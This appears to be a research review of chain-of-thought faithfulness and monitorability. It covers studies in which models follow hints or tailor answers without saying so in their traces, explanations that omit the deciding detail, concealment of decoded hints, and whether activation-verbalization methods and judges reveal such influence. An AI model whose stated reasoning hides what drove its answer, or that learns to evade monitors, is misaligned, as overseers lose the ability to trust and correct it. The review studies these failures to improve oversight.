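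When the user's preference came from a tool, all 15 models were less likely to state in their reasoning traces that they had decided to tailor the answer to it, even though the text was identical. This gap, measured only on answers that matched the preference, ranged from 8 to 77 percentage points. The models also stated this less often when they had to infer the preference from raw material. They could generally read the cues, since each of the 11 models that were asked directly about the preference identified it more than 80% of the time. Telling the models that someone would monitor their reasoning didn't reliably close the gap.

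However, an answer can match a cue by coincidence, so a reasoning trace that doesn't mention the cue hasn't always left out something that influenced the answer. Each scenario had cues for both sides, and answers matched the cue 43% to 58% of the time. A model that ignored the cue and simply took a side could match it about half the time. Gema and colleagues reduced this problem, but didn't remove it, by including only cases where the model had not committed to a side without the cue.

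According to *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026), no leading developer reports a comprehensive set of faithfulness tests. Anthropic and OpenAI publish some results but measure faithfulness differently.

### What silence about a hint doesn't prove

A hint can influence an answer through a trace that never mentions the hint. For example, the hint may lead the model to write arguments for option B, and those arguments may then lead it to choose B. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2026) found evidence of this using causal mediation analysis, which estimates how much of a hint's effect passes through the trace. In some models, other tests rated as faithful more than half of the traces that the hint test had flagged as unfaithful. Letting the models generate more text also increased mentions of the hint, to as much as 90% in some settings.

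*Unfaithful chain of thought as nudged reasoning* suggests that models may omit hints because mentioning them serves no purpose. Sentences in a trace generally help the model reach its answer, and naming the professor may not. Such a trace can still help someone check the argument for B, but it would mislead a reader who wants to know which part of the input decided the answer.

A more direct test would measure a hint's effect inside the model and compare it with what the trace acknowledges. *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability* (2026) tried this with activation patching and found almost no correlation between the two. It used only about 30 traces, so the result is inconclusive.

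### Misquoted input and reasons that made no difference

Few studies directly check whether a trace restates its input accurately. One that does is *Should We be Pedantic About Reasoning Errors in Machine Translation?* (2026), in which a language model compares a source sentence with the trace and the finished translation. It flags statements in the trace that the source doesn't support, such as invented facts or wrong word meanings, and separately flags decisions in the trace that the translation doesn't follow.

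*From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) deliberately creates errors of this kind. In its example, a girl has 5 apples and buys 3 more. The researchers change the model's written step to "She buys 7 more apples", for a total of 12, and let the model continue. The model may continue with 12, correct the step to match the problem, or answer 8 despite the edit. In the last case, the trace misstates the problem but the answer is right, so checking only the answer would not reveal the error.

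A correct trace doesn't guarantee a correct answer. *How Do Answer Tokens Read Reasoning Traces?* (2026) describes a case in which a model misread a maths problem, then in its trace corrected itself and reached the right result, but still gave a wrong answer.

It is harder to show that a model cited something that had no influence on its forecast. Researchers could remove a cited article and see whether the forecast stays the same. But if two articles report the same event, removing only one may change nothing even though the model relied on that information, so researchers would have to remove both.

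*ReasoningFlow* (2026) found that about 89% of the erroneous steps in DeepSeek-R1's traces for AIME, a mathematics competition, were not used to derive the final answer. Often the model had abandoned that line of reasoning. A mistake in a trace therefore may not have affected the answer.

*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (Mayne, Kang and colleagues, 2026) gives a clearer case of a stated reason that didn't decide the answer. The researchers asked GPT-5.2 about a vehicle that would kill four men if it continued straight and four women if it swerved. The model chose to continue, citing a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and women, the model chose to swerve. The principle applied equally in both versions, so it can't explain why the choice changed, and the explanation left out the detail that had changed.

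### How much explanations help to predict behaviour

Such failures can make explanations look useless, but Mayne and colleagues found that they usually contain real information. They tested 18 models on 7,000 pairs of similar cases, such as two patients who differ in age and cholesterol. Another model saw the first model's answer to one case and predicted its answer to the other, with and without its explanation. The researchers measured the share of possible improvement that the explanation delivered:

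$$\text{gain} = \frac{\text{Acc}_{\text{with}} - \text{Acc}_{\text{without}}}{1 - \text{Acc}_{\text{without}}}$$

If explanations raise the predictor models' accuracy from 70% to 79%, they add 9 of a possible 30 points, which counts as a gain of 30%. The measured gains ranged from 11% to 37%. A model's own explanations also helped more than those from other models that had given the same answer, which suggests that its explanations contain some information specific to it. The conclusion held when the researchers used reasoning traces instead of explanations written for users. But 5% to 15% of explanations led all five predictor models to the wrong prediction.

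*An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026) asked models to edit a text so that their own answer to it would change. This directly tests whether a model can identify a part of the input that matters to its answer. Each doubling in model size was associated with a 12-point rise in the success rate. Larger models' edits also matched human explanations more closely, so these models may have succeeded partly by picking out what ought to change the answer.

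### When the answer depends on written steps

Traces are more informative when a model can't reach the answer without them. Dhoot tested this in *LLM CoTs remain monitorable* by comparing simple hints with hints the model had to decode, using 11 models from six families. One of the harder hints numbers the letters from A = 0 and gives the correct option as (X + D) mod 4. Since X is 23 and D is 3, this is 26 mod 4 = 2, or option C.

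All the models followed simple hints without saying so in their reasoning traces more often than chance would predict. The excess ranged from 3 percentage points in GPT-OSS-120B to 38 in GPT-5.5. With harder hints, the excess was at most 5 points, and models that used a hint generally worked it out openly in the trace. The excess may be smaller partly because models couldn't decode the harder hints or chose not to try. Dhoot acknowledges that the experiment can't distinguish these explanations from models being more open about using harder hints.

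Models also differ in which tasks they can do without written steps. Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 could decode hints that involved multiplying large numbers without writing anything, while most of the other models could not. Even when models could decode a hint silently, they usually reasoned about it openly. In a wider set of tests, no combination of model and task had a concealment rate above 30%. Dhoot cautions that this openness could disappear if developers trained models to avoid detection by monitors.

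The forecasting results fit this pattern. The trace of a long calculation contains the intermediate results, but a model may need no written steps to connect an article to the forecast it supports. A trace that records a calculation well can therefore still be a poor record of which evidence the model relied on.

### Putting hidden states into words

Some researchers try to avoid the trace by having a second model describe the first model's hidden states. The descriptions read like ordinary English, but as with the trace, it is unclear where their content comes from.

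*Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues, 2025) examines two such methods. Patchscopes copies a hidden state into another prompt and lets a model continue the text. Latent Interpretation Tuning (LIT) trains a model to answer questions about the hidden states from a whole passage. Earlier studies had tested these methods on questions such as the currency of a country mentioned in the text. Li and colleagues added a control in which the same model received the text and the question but no hidden states.

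| Average accuracy | LIT | Patchscopes | Text only, no hidden states |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 64% | 38% | 64% |
| Ministral-8B | 61% | 27% | 68% |

The control did at least as well as both methods, so success on these questions doesn't show that a description reveals anything beyond the text. The text can be recovered from the hidden states. When the researchers reconstructed the passage from all its hidden states and gave a model only the reconstruction, the model matched LIT on most of the tasks.

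To separate what the two models know, Li and colleagues taught the first one invented attributes of invented people. Neither method recovered any of these facts from that model's states. They then taught similar facts only to the model that writes the descriptions, and it gave the "correct" attributes in 12% to 50% of cases. Some of these answers could be lucky guesses, because each attribute had at most ten options, but none could have come from the first model, which had never learned the facts.

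### Descriptions that name an influence

Natural language autoencoders, developed at Anthropic, add a check on the descriptions. One model turns a hidden state *h* into a short text *z*, and a second tries to reconstruct the state from the text alone. As *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) describes it, training minimizes

$$\mathbb{E}\big[1 - \cos(\mathrm{AR}(z),\, h)\big]$$

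where AR(*z*) is the reconstructed state and the cosine is 1 when both states point in the same direction. A vague description would make reconstruction difficult. However, the models first learn from summaries of the preceding text written by Claude, according to *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026). They therefore start out describing what the model has read, which need not be what it will use.

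Sood, in *Natural Language Autoencoders can verbalize influence*, tested whether the descriptions could show that an influence had changed an answer. A Qwen and a Gemma model answered survey questions with and without an influence, such as a statement that most people had chosen option C. The autoencoders described the state at the end of the influenced prompt, and a simple classifier tried to recover three things from the words of each description:

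- The direction of the influence, with an AUC of 0.81 or higher where Sood could measure it.
- The model's answer, with an AUC of at least 0.98.
- Whether the influence had changed the answer, with an AUC of only 0.58 to 0.60.

For two of the influences, Sood also used the answer alone to predict whether it had changed, and this worked about as well as using the description. A linear probe on the same states did better, with AUCs of 0.68 and 0.86, so the descriptions had left out some relevant information. The probe had an advantage because it was trained on this exact question. On another dataset, predictions from the descriptions reached AUCs of 0.83 to 0.92, but that dataset contained only 32 distinct claims, and similar wording may have made the task easier.

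Sood then added a sentence to each description stating whether the influence had changed the answer. True sentences didn't help the second model reconstruct the hidden state any more than false ones did, so training may have given the autoencoder no reason to report whether the answer had changed. This is also inherently difficult to determine, because it depends on what the model would have answered without the influence. The hidden state comes only from the prompt with the influence, and the model has no need to work out what it would have answered otherwise.

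Having another model read the descriptions is not a safe solution. Sood added a distinctive word to every description from a run where the influence had changed the answer, and to no others. A judge that noticed the word could have identified every such case when shown pairs of descriptions, but Sood's judge was right 43% of the time for Qwen and 70.5% for Gemma.

*Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) includes a control like Li and colleagues' in its tests. One task is to identify the native language of people who wrote essays in English. The researchers ask Qwen3-8B in 32 different ways, giving it either the essay or descriptions of its own hidden states for the essay. If the model answers better from the descriptions than from the essay, the descriptions have revealed information that it did not report when asked about the essay directly.
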